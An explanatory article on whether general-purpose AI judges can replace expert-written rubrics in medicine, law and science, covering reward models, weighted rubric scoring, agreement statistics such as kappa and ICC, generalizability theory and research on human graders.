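# Can general-purpose AI judges replace expert-written rubrics in medicine, law and science?

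## General AI judges, reward models and expert rubrics

An AI judge is a language model that grades text. Developers use AI judges to compare chatbots, score benchmarks and provide feedback for training other models. A short program can grade a multiple-choice test, but a reply to a worried patient, a legal memo or an explanation of a chemical reaction needs a judge, because many wordings can be right and only someone who knows the field can spot some of the errors. That judge used to be a physician, lawyer or researcher, who often worked from a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached.

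General judges, which are general-purpose models with no training for the field, now do much of this grading. Whether they can replace the expert depends on whether they are replacing the expert's hours of marking or the expert's knowledge of what a good answer contains.

### How a model grades an answer

An ordinary language model can judge an answer when given a prompt that contains the question, the answer and an instruction. It generates its verdict as text. In the simplest version, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used as a baseline, the instruction is to rate overall quality from 1 to 10, and the model returns one number.

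Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They distinguished single-answer grading from pairwise comparison, where the model picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Some benchmarks also have the model rank several answers at once.

Pairwise comparison picks up small differences that single scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Those models are long out of date, but running each pair in both orders to address this problem is still common practice.

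A pairwise verdict also does not show whether either answer is good enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) therefore associates single-answer scoring with uses that need an absolute measure of quality, such as rubric grading and feedback to students. Medicine has many such uses, because the better of two replies can still be dangerous.

In the 2023 study, GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That result did much to make AI judges respectable. But the study used everyday chatbot tasks such as writing, role-play and general knowledge, and it tested whether GPT-4 picked the answer people liked better.

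### How a reward model differs

A reward model also turns an answer into a number, but it gets its standard from training. Developers collect pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better, then adjust the model until the chosen answer tends to score higher. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

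P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training raises this probability for the pairs in the data. With scores of 2 and 1, A should win 73% of the time. The same is true with scores of 102 and 101, because the formula uses only the difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the absolute value of such a reward therefore has no meaning as a probability. A hospital cannot tell from a reward of 4.1 whether a reply is safe, only that it would probably beat one with a reward of 3.

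Scalar reward models output only a number. Generative reward models write out a judgment before giving a preference, which makes them easier to inspect, but *CAMEL* (2026) notes that they use more compute as their judgments get longer. *RightDiff* (2026) treats prompted judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models as three families. Generative reward models differ from prompted judges mainly in being trained to grade.

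For expert fields, the practical difference is that a general judge can take a new standard from its prompt, while a scalar reward model's standard is stored in its weights and comes from the people who labelled its training pairs of responses. The content of a general judge's prompt therefore matters a good deal.

### What the judge can be given

There are four basic set-ups, and Gunjal and colleagues used all of them in one study of medicine and science. One of their questions was how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (blood that is far too acidic) should receive in the first four hours.

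A judge given no extra material has only the question, the answer and the 1-to-10 scale, so it must rely on its own knowledge to assess the dose.

Generic criteria add a checklist that is the same for every question. The study's list had four items: no factual errors, completeness, concision and practical helpfulness. These specify which general qualities count, but the judge must still work out whether a particular answer has them.

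A reference answer is a sample solution that a judge can compare with a response. In this example, it calculates 780 milliequivalents from the standard formula but recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction carries risks. A judge can use it to recognize that "780" alone is wrong, even without prior knowledge of those risks.

An instance rubric breaks the expected answer to a single question into criteria and assigns points to each. The rubric for this question gives 5 points for the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the first correction is partial, and fewer for less important criteria.

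In practice, studies mix these approaches. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, classifies methods by what the grade is based on and finds judges that combine generic criteria with a reference answer. It puts pairwise comparison in its own class because each answer is graded against the other. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges with no aid, a rubric, a reference or both, and found that the aids helped but were not always enough.

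Papers use the word "rubric" differently. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), by Chen, Han and colleagues, defines it as a structured set of explicit criteria and distinguishes three types: holistic (one overall judgment), analytic (a score per dimension) and atomic (a yes or no per item). Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, uses the word for the whole scoring standard, including the official answer. A reported benefit from "the rubric" may therefore come from the official answer.

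### The arithmetic of a weighted rubric

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A paediatrician writes four criteria for a good reply, and the chatbot's reply meets three.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby seen urgently | +10 | yes |
| Lists danger signs such as poor feeding or laboured breathing | +5 | no |
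| Uses plain, calm language | +3 | yes |
| Suggests ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at this age | −8 | yes |

A criterion with minus points describes a fault, so meeting it costs points. The score is the sum of the points for every criterion met, divided by the sum of the positive points:

(10 + 3 − 8) / (10 + 5 + 3) = 5/18 = 0.28

A judge without the rubric might well give the same reply 8 or 9 out of 10, because it is fluent and kind and its main advice is right. A capable model's training data probably included the fact about ibuprofen, so the model may catch the slip. But the prompt doesn't instruct it to check, or to cancel most of the credit for the central advice because of this slip. That weighting is a clinical decision, which the paediatrician recorded in the rubric.

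*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with weights from −10 to +10. It takes the formula from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. Because the denominator leaves out the minus points, a score can fall below zero. A reply that only suggested ibuprofen would get −8/18, or −0.44. *PRBench* also has a second formula, for comparing categories of criteria, which rescales scores so that the worst possible reply gets 0. Under that formula the chatbot's reply gets (5 + 8) / (18 + 8) = 0.50, nearly double its first score, with the same criteria ticked. Scores from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if they are calculated the same way.

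The judge can assess each criterion separately while a program adds up the points, or it can receive the whole rubric and return one overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues tried both. In the second method, the weights are only guidance, which the model may follow loosely.

### Three meanings of "stand in"

A model can do an expert's work in three ways. It can apply a rubric the expert wrote, replacing a human grader. It can grade without a domain rubric, using its own knowledge in place of the expert's standard. Or it can write the rubric, for itself or another model to apply. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others.

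*PRBench* provides good evidence on how well models apply a rubric. Two experts and several models marked whether each criterion was present in replies to 101 tasks. GPT-4.1's agreement with the two experts averaged 0.605 on Cohen's kappa (explained below), compared with 0.589 between the experts themselves. In the example of the feverish baby, a result like this would show that a model can tell whether a reply suggests ibuprofen, but not that it would have thought to penalise the suggestion without a rubric.

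Findings that AI judges agree with experts as well as experts agree with each other are often cited as evidence that the judges can grade without expert-written criteria, even though experts wrote the criteria used in those comparisons. The criteria account for much of the agreement. *PRBench* required each criterion to be answerable with yes or no and to contain all the information needed to score it. Such criteria are meant to remove the need for expertise in grading, so high agreement in applying them should be expected if the rubric writers did their job.

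*Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, states the general principle that validation applies to the complete instrument, including the model version, prompt, rubric, scale and any threshold. If the rubric is removed, the earlier validation no longer applies.

When a model writes the rubric, expert knowledge can still enter through reference answers, as in the bicarbonate rubric above. Gunjal and colleagues had too few expert-written rubrics to train on, so they had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics from existing reference answers. For the bicarbonate rubric, a model supplied the points and priorities and took the figure of 150 from the reference answer.

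### What the agreement statistics measure

Suppose an expert and a judge each check the same 100 criteria, and each marks 90 as met and 10 as not met. Both mark the same 84 as met and the same 4 as not met, so their raw agreement is 88%, which seems high.

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Two raters who each answered "met" at random 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so an observed agreement of 88% gives (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and human experts across ten studies, and treats the gap between raw agreement and kappa as informative in itself.

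Macro F1 treats one rater's labels as correct. For each label, it combines the share of the judge's uses that were right with the share of true cases the judge found. It then averages the labels equally, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the example, "met" gets 0.93 and "not met" gets 0.40, for a macro F1 of 0.67. The same 100 checks give 88% agreement and a kappa of 0.33. The choice of metric can even reverse a ranking. In *PRBench*, the human experts score slightly below GPT-4.1 on kappa and slightly above it on macro F1.

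Average agreement can also hide poor agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.66 between three judges and a human consensus on chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. For individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge.

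Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, which makes little sense for grades. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three grades counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation measures how closely they follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their rank order. Neither detects that one rater always scores lower than another by a fixed amount, as an example with two invented raters on a 20-point scale shows.

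| Answer | Rater A | Rater B | A, pass mark 10 | B, pass mark 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | fail | fail |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | pass | fail |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | pass | fail |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | pass | pass |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | pass | pass |

Both correlations are exactly 1.00, and the raters would agree on every pairwise comparison. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.72 on the scores, and Cohen's kappa is 0.29 on the pass/fail decision. The three-point difference does not matter for a leaderboard, as Nagl observes of a similar case, but it decides the result for a candidate near the pass mark. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal case solutions, therefore reports the average size of the judge's error and a pass/fail kappa alongside its correlations. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) adds signed bias, the average of judge score minus human score, to show the direction of the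 error. Here, subtracting A's scores from B's gives a signed bias of −3.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. One form requires raters to give the same score, not just the same ranking, so a rater who is harsher than the others lowers it. In this form, the ICC for the five answers above is 0.77. Studies report the ICC either for a single rater or for the average of several, and the figure for the average is always higher if the raters agree at all.

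A low ICC does not always mean that judges are inconsistent. Lin had six model configurations grade answers to Taiwanese exam questions. The ICC was 0.47 for questions whose source published no rubric and about 0.95 for questions with multi-level rubrics. Yet the judges differed from one another by about the same number of points in both groups. The ICC was lower in the first group because the answers all received similar marks, so these differences made up a larger share of the variation.

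A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which human scores it is compared with. Averaging several experts' scores cancels some of their individual quirks, so a judge will usually agree more with the average than with any one expert. Nagl found that legal studies tend to compare the judge with a majority or mean of the human scores but compare the humans with each other, which favours the judge. *PRBench* avoids this by comparing each judge with one expert at a time.

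## Generalizability theory and what it can say about a judge

Agreement statistics such as kappa compare raters on answers they have all graded, so they leave out the luck in which questions are chosen. A student who happens to get familiar experiments, or an AI system that happens to get questions close to its training data, will score well however closely the raters agree. Generalizability theory estimates the error from questions and from raters in one calculation, so a researcher can see which causes more error and what it would take to reduce it.

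Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in 1963. With Harinder Nanda, they expanded it into a book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, in 1972. In the older classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus a single error term. Cronbach and his colleagues split that error by cause.

In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish, such as students or AI systems. A facet is a condition of the grading that could have been different, such as the task, the rater or the day.

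### A science exam with five tasks and three raters

About 600 Californian schools took part in a voluntary science assessment in 1989–90. Students spent around 15 minutes at each of five stations, where they tested which materials conduct electricity, classified leaves, identified a rock, measured properties of water and investigated why the fish in a lake were dying. Teams of teachers had written a rubric for each task, with a scale from 0 (no attempt) to 4 (outstanding). Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) analysed the scores of 120 students in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*. Each of three raters had scored every student on every task, which is called a fully crossed design.

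Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, uses these data as a worked example. With p for persons, t for tasks and r for raters, the variance of a single score is the sum of seven variance components:

σ²(X) = σ²(p) + σ²(t) + σ²(r) + σ²(pt) + σ²(pr) + σ²(tr) + σ²(ptr)

A G study (generalizability study) estimates each component, usually by analysis of variance. The California data gave these values.

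| Component | Estimate | Share of total | What a large value would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.298 | 29% | Students differ in overall skill |
| Task | 0.092 | 9% | Some tasks are harder than others |
| Rater | 0.003 | 0% | Some raters are more severe than others |
| Person × task | 0.493 | 48% | Different students do well on different tasks |
| Person × rater | 0.000 | 0% | Raters rank the students differently |
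| Task × rater | 0.002 | 0% | Raters are severe on different tasks |
| Residual | 0.148 | 14% | The three-way interaction and everything unexplained |

The person component, 0.298, is the variance of the students' universe scores. A student's universe score is the average score the student would get across every task and every rater that the examiners would have accepted. It is the counterpart of the true score in classical theory.

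The person-by-task component is much larger. A student who was good with rocks was often not good with leaves, so five tasks gave only a rough estimate of general science skill. Shavelson and colleagues found the same pattern in four other data sets, including some on Marine riflemen and Navy machinists doing parts of their jobs. The person-by-task component was the largest source of error each time, at 48% to 82% of total variance.

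Differences between raters accounted for very little of the variation in scores. Brennan attributes this to well-defined rubrics and well-trained raters, and he points to much older studies in which teachers graded without agreed rubrics and their grades ranged widely. The finding therefore applies to raters who had a rubric for each task, and it gives no reason to expect the same consistency from raters, human or AI, who have none.

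### Predicting the reliability of other designs

A D study (decision study) uses the variance components to predict how much error scores would have with other numbers of tasks and raters. Averaging over nₜ tasks and nᵣ raters divides every component that contains t by nₜ and every component that contains r by nᵣ. Which components count as error depends on the decision.

If only the ranking of students matters, a hard task or a severe rater does no harm, because it lowers everyone's score equally. The error then consists of the interactions that involve persons. This is the relative error:

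σ²(δ) = σ²(pt)/nₜ + σ²(pr)/nᵣ + σ²(ptr)/(nₜnᵣ)

If the level of the score matters, as it does with a pass mark, hard tasks and severe raters count too. The absolute error is:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(t)/nₜ + σ²(r)/nᵣ + σ²(tr)/(nₜnᵣ)

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

Generalizability coefficient: Eρ² = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(δ))

Dependability: Φ = σ²(p) / (σ²(p) + σ²(Δ))

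For five tasks and three raters, the relative error is 0.493/5 + 0/3 + 0.148/15 = 0.1085, and the generalizability coefficient is 0.298/(0.298 + 0.1085) = 0.73. The same calculation works for other designs.

| Design | Scores per student | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 rater | 1 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 5 tasks, 3 raters | 15 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10 tasks, 1 rater | 10 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
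| 1 task, unlimited raters | unlimited | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Using ten tasks with one rater is more reliable than using five tasks with three raters, and it takes a third less grading. With a single task, the generalizability coefficient cannot exceed 0.298/(0.298 + 0.493) = 0.38 however many raters there are, because adding raters does not reduce the person-by-task variance component.

Studies of agreement can hide this limit. Suppose two raters score the same students on one task and a researcher correlates their scores. Both raters see the same rock expert do well with rocks, so the person-by-task variation raises their agreement instead of lowering it. Brennan shows that the correlation is approximately

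(σ²(p) + σ²(pt)) / (σ²(p) + σ²(pt) + σ²(pr) + σ²(ptr))

which comes to 0.791/0.939 = 0.84 for the California data. The raters agree well about how each student did on that task, yet one rater's score on it has a reliability of only 0.32 as a measure of skill in science. In Brennan's words, the task is "hidden and fixed": every student did the same one, so nothing in the data shows how much it mattered.

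The California analysis also had a hidden facet, occasion, because students did each task only once. The large person-by-task component could therefore include day-to-day changes in a student's performance, an objection Cronbach and three colleagues raised in 1997. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up by the researchers behind the 1993 work, reanalysed the data and accepted that part of what had looked like variation between tasks was variation between occasions on the same task. This matters in practice because choosing more similar tasks would not reduce variation between occasions.

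### Carrying the design over to AI judges

Researchers have already applied the theory to AI graders. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) covers human and AI raters on a Chinese-language exam. *Reliability*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on measuring AI, keeps the seven components but substitutes AI models for students and benchmark questions for tasks. The occasion facet also applies, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If researchers collect only one answer per system per question, they cannot tell whether a poor answer reflects a weakness on that question or bad luck.

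Researchers have to choose the object of measurement, because graders score answers but many users want to compare the systems that wrote them. Shavelson and colleagues reanalysed the California data with schools rather than students as the object, using 15 schools with eight students each. Differences between schools accounted for only 7% of the variance, and differences between students at the same school, which had been the signal, became error. They estimated that ranking schools with a reliability of 0.80 would take 100 students per school on five tasks, and that judging each school's level on its own would take the same number of students on 12 tasks.

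An invented example shows how the choice affects AI grading. Suppose a G study of medical chatbots finds these variance components: system 0.20, question 0.30, judge 0.06, system-by-question 0.40, system-by-judge 0.05, question-by-judge 0.05 and residual 0.30. The reliability of the same judges would then vary greatly with the decision being made.

| Decision | Design | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
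| Rank the systems | 100 questions, 1 judge | 0.78 |
| Rank the systems | 50 questions, 2 judges | 0.85 |
| Rank the systems | Unlimited questions, 1 judge | 0.80 |
| Compare a system with a fixed standard | 100 questions, 1 judge | 0.62 |
| Pass or fail one answer | 1 judge | 0.57 |
| Pass or fail one answer | 4 judges | 0.84 |

When the aim is to rank systems, a judge's overall severity cancels out. The system-by-judge component does not cancel, because it reflects a judge's liking for particular systems, perhaps for their style or length. More questions leave it untouched. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives the resulting ceiling for a single judge with unlimited questions:

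σ²(s) / (σ²(s) + σ²(sj))

where s stands for systems and j for judges. Here it is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80. It is the mirror image of the single-task ceiling in the California exam, where more raters could not help. In the example, splitting 100 gradings between two judges is therefore better than giving one judge any number of questions.

When a system is compared with a fixed standard, the judge's severity also counts as error. This is the main reason the reliability for 100 questions and one judge falls from 0.78 to 0.62.

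The calculation changes again when deciding whether to pass a single answer. A patient receives one reply to one question, so it no longer matters that the chatbot would have done better on another. Brennan's formulas for a fixed task therefore move the variation in the chatbot's performance between questions from the error to the signal, which becomes 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60. But the judge's mistakes can't be averaged over other questions, so all four components that involve the judge count in full and add up to 0.46. A hospital checking one reply can't reduce random grading errors by adding questions, as a benchmark developer can. It can only add judges, repeat the grading or use a better method.

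Even a good coefficient is an average over everything graded, and errors matter most near the pass mark. Brennan gives an example for the California exam with eight tasks, one rater and a pass mark of 2. A score of 2.6 or higher would give 95% confidence in a pass, and 1.4 or lower would give the same confidence in a fail. Scores in between leave the decision in doubt, though most of the doubt comes from the tasks, not the rater.

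### Fixed, random and hidden facets

Whether a facet adds error depends on how widely the conclusion is meant to apply. A facet is random if its conditions are a sample from a larger set, and fixed if the conclusion covers only the conditions in the study. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang, 2025) analyzes 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren. Two raters scored each text on eight scales, such as organization, vocabulary and spelling. For the same scores, dependability was 0.89 when the paper treats the scales as a sample of possible scales, and 0.95 when it treats them as a complete list of what counts.

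The same choice arises with rubrics for AI answers. An expert who writes an instance rubric picks the criteria that matter for that question, which is a good argument for treating them as fixed. Generic criteria such as completeness and concision look more like a sample, because another researcher could easily have chosen others.

Researchers disagree about whether to treat judges as fixed or random. Anand treats them as a sample from a universe of acceptable judges and insists that a study must state that universe. Including weak or outdated judges can lower the ceiling a great deal. For the MT-Bench questions, Anand's estimate was about 0.80 with six current judges and 0.60 with nine that included older and weaker ones. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the judge as fixed because researchers pick a model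 deliberately and rarely want to generalize to a population of models. Messing still recommends reporting how results change with the judge, and includes that variation in the projected error.

In the invented chatbot example, treating the judge as fixed raises the coefficient for 100 questions from 0.78 to 0.97, because the judge's tendency to score particular systems higher now counts as signal instead of error. The coefficient then supports only the claim that this judge scores system A's answers higher, not that system A gives better answers. The narrower claim may be enough for a company that will use the same judge every day for internal comparisons, but someone choosing a medical chatbot needs the broader one.

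Messing treats differently worded prompts as a random sample, provided that they all measure the same thing. The rubric, answer format and scoring method must stay the same, and switching to step-by-step reasoning generally counts as a different design. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), by contrast, treats a basic prompt, a step-by-step prompt and a prompt that imitates document retrieval as samples from one set of common strategies. Messing's stricter rule suits the comparison of judges with and without expert rubrics, because removing a rubric can change what the judge is grading. Averaging the two sets of scores would hide that change. Brennan similarly argues that if human graders' scores depend on the rubric, nobody can interpret them without knowing which rubric the graders used.

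Many evaluations use one judge with one prompt, which makes both hidden fixed facets. Without a second judge or wording to compare, no calculation can recover the judge's share of the variance. A severe judge shifts all the scores by an unknown amount, and a judge that favours a certain style makes answers in that style look better. Messing's simulations show that collecting more questions can make the usual confidence interval less likely to contain the right value, because the interval narrows while the error from the judge and the prompt stays the same size.

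An expert rubric can also have an unmeasured facet, the expert who wrote it. Brennan, writing about early computer scoring, warned that different experts might develop different scoring rules. Similarly, an AI judge may apply one physician's rubric with perfect consistency, but a second physician might have chosen other criteria or weights, and data from one rubric cannot show how much the scores would change.

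### An error-free grader with a reliability of 0.52

Some reliability statistics need only one round of grading and no correct labels, so they appeal to anyone with a single AI judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested what these statistics measure by comparing an AI judge with a grader that makes no mistakes.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten elements, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Each missing element had a 65% chance of being replaced by a distractor, a sentence on the same subtopic with different content. In an answer about refrigerators, one distractor reverses the direction of heat flow during evaporation. Because Zhu assembled the answers piece by piece, Zhu knew the correct verdict on every element, called the gold label, in advance.

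Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, judged whether each element was present. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers and got 4.72% of those verdicts wrong. In the refrigerator answer, it rejected the distractor but gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

Zhu then calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, a 1937 measure of internal consistency for yes-or-no items:

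KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²)

K is the number of checklist elements, pⱼ is the share of answers credited with element j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that contain one element tend to contain the others. It was 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the gold labels, which contain no errors.

A perfect grader would have received almost the same figure as the judge's 0.522, because the formula has terms for answers and elements but none for the grader. The figure is therefore not evidence that the judge was mediocre. It follows from how Zhu built the answers. The gold labels for pairs of elements had an average correlation of 0.098, and a standard formula for ten such elements gives (10 × 0.098)/(1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52.

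The near-perfect match was partly luck. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have dropped to about 0.47. But the judge tended to make several errors in the same answer, which made its verdicts look more consistent and brought the coefficient back up. Mistakes can therefore raise this kind of reliability as well as lower it.

Zhu also simulated sets of answers that differed in spread. At a spread of 0, every answer had a 50% chance of containing each element. At 0.8, the chance ranged from 10% for the weakest answers to 90% for the strongest. The table gives the average KR-20 for graders with different error rates.

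| Spread of the answers | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 |

With the error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on the answers. A grader with a 20% error rate on varied answers gets 0.457, slightly more than a grader with half that error rate on less varied answers. Lin's low ICC for exam answers with similar marks has the same cause, which affects every coefficient of this family, however good the grader is.

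The same problem affects two statistics that look like the accuracy of a pass/fail decision. Φ(λ) is a version of dependability for a particular pass mark λ. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail matches the result that an answer's true score would give. Zhu calculated both statistics for the judge and for the error-free labels.

| Elements needed to pass | Judge's actual accuracy | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), error-free | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, error-free |
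|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

An error-free grader has an accuracy of 1 at every pass mark, so neither statistic estimates the grader's accuracy. Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability. Livingston–Lewis treats the ten elements as a sample from a longer list, so it counts the choice of elements as error. That is reasonable for a test developer who wants to know whether a passing result would still be a pass on a different checklist, but it doesn't help someone check whether the judge applied this checklist correctly.

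Zhu's experiment is a limited test of AI judges because it used one model and the elements appeared word for word in the answers, which makes the task closer to finding sentences than to assessing science. The judge's 4.72% error rate would probably be higher with a realistic rubric. But the main argument does not depend on the judge's skill, because a formula without a term for the grader cannot isolate the grader's errors.

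### Measuring the judge itself

With gold labels, a researcher can count the judge's errors directly. Zhu's judge credited 10.4% of the elements that were absent and missed 0.1% of those that were present. These error rates are much more useful than a coefficient of 0.52, because they show that the judge is lenient and that a pass mark based on its scores will let too many answers through. An equally lenient judge might credit the reply about the feverish baby with danger signs that the reply never listed.

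The judge's errors can also reveal faults in the rubric. The 13 questions with usable verdicts had ten checklist lines each, and five of those 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. A rubric writer could start by rewriting those five.

A judge's accuracy should account for missing verdicts. At a pass mark of five elements, the judge was 92.8% accurate on the 180 answers with usable output. If the 30 unusable outputs count as errors, its accuracy falls to 79.5%.

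Without gold labels, researchers can still vary the grading. If several judges score the same answers, researchers can estimate how much the judges differ in severity and how much they disagree about particular answers or systems. To measure the effect of the prompt, Zhu proposes having one judge grade 210 answers under three wordings of the same instruction, with the checklist unchanged. Zhu simulated this design but did not run it on a real judge. In the simulation, three wordings were too few for one study to estimate dependability precisely. For a simulated judge whose verdicts depended only on the answer and the wording, dependability averaged 0.87 over many studies, but most individual studies gave values between 0.67 and 0.99.

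Running the same prompt again is easier but less informative, because it measures only the randomness in the model's output. In a small pilot, Zhu's judge gave 20 answers identical scores on both runs, for a reliability of 1.000. A judge that scored answers by their length would get the same result.

Adding judges does not remove an error they share. As *Reliability* points out, two judges that both favour whichever answer comes first can agree closely and both be wrong, and the variance components will not show it. Swapping the order of the answers exposes that bias, but there is no such mechanical test for a medical error that all the judges make. Finding that error takes someone who knows the right answer.

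Zhu knew the right answers because they were built into the experiment. A real discharge letter or legal memo has no answer key, so researchers have to get their gold labels from physicians and lawyers, whose scores also vary with the rater, the task and the rubric.

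## How reliably people grade with rubrics

Without agreed criteria, experienced readers give the same piece of writing very different grades. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had many readers grade the same student papers. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers. Some readers cared most about ideas, others about organization, wording or grammar. A reader could apply such a preference consistently to every paper and still disagree with other readers.

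CHANCE's *The Grabovsky Curve* describes the same problem in essay exams of the early 20th century. Different expert raters' scores for one essay varied about as much as one rater's scores for different examinees. Examiners at the time concluded that raters needed better training. Ninety years later, the psychometrician Darrell Bock analysed a Californian exam for teachers and again found that the variance due to raters equalled the variance due to examinees.

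### What makes graders agree

Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics in 2007. They concluded that rubrics can raise agreement between raters, especially if the rubrics are analytic, written for the particular task, and accompanied by example answers or rater training.

Each of these features leaves less to the rater's own judgment. An analytic rubric sets how much ideas count relative to grammar. A task-specific criterion replaces "sound reasoning" with the specific reasoning the question requires. Examples show the difference between an adequate answer and a good one. Training gives raters a chance to discover that they interpret a criterion differently before they assign real grades.

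Jonsson and Svingby also concluded that using a rubric does not by itself make a judgment valid. *A review of rubric use in higher education* reports that rubrics tend to give raters a fairly common interpretation of students' work, but that research needs to pay more attention to validity. For example, two paediatricians could agree perfectly on whether a reply about a feverish baby uses calm language. If the most dangerous sentence in the reply was about ibuprofen and the rubric had no line about it, their score would ignore that sentence.

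The best type of rubric also depends on whether the results are for individuals or a whole population. The Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020), in a guide adapted partly from Jonsson and Svingby, associates analytic rubrics with more accurate results for individuals. It describes holistic rubrics as easier and cheaper for large assessments that report only on a whole population.

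Raters differ even with a good rubric. Nagl cites evidence that raters using the same rubric vary in severity and interpret its criteria differently, and that shared criteria did not make law marking consistent when nobody moderated the marks. High-stakes exams therefore add other controls. Graders practise on common scripts, organizers include scripts with known scores to detect graders whose severity is drifting, and a second person grades independently. The new US bar exam, NextGen, uses such methods for its written answers.

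### Checklists and overall ratings in medicine

Medical schools have compared detailed rubrics with expert impressions for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates perform a clinical task at each of a series of short stations. An examiner can tick off actions on a checklist written for that station, much like an instance rubric. Or the examiner can use a global rating scale, which applies the same general criteria, such as organization or technical skill, to every station.

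In 1996, Glenn Regehr and colleagues tested checklists and global rating scales on 53 surgery residents with one to six years of training. Each resident performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations, and two qualified surgeons marked each station. One surgeon completed a checklist and then a global scale, while the other used only the global scale. The researchers reported in 1998 that global ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores and better at separating junior from senior residents. Filling in the checklist first did not improve the global ratings.

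Checklists can penalize expertise. When Brian Hodges and colleagues compared students, residents and experienced family physicians in 1999, the experienced physicians received better global ratings than the trainees but lower checklist scores. An experienced doctor may need only a few questions to reach a diagnosis, and so scores lower on a checklist that gives a point per question. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a thesis from the University of Ottawa, describes the resulting view that checklists are too detailed and that generic scales are more reliable and better at distinguishing levels of performance.

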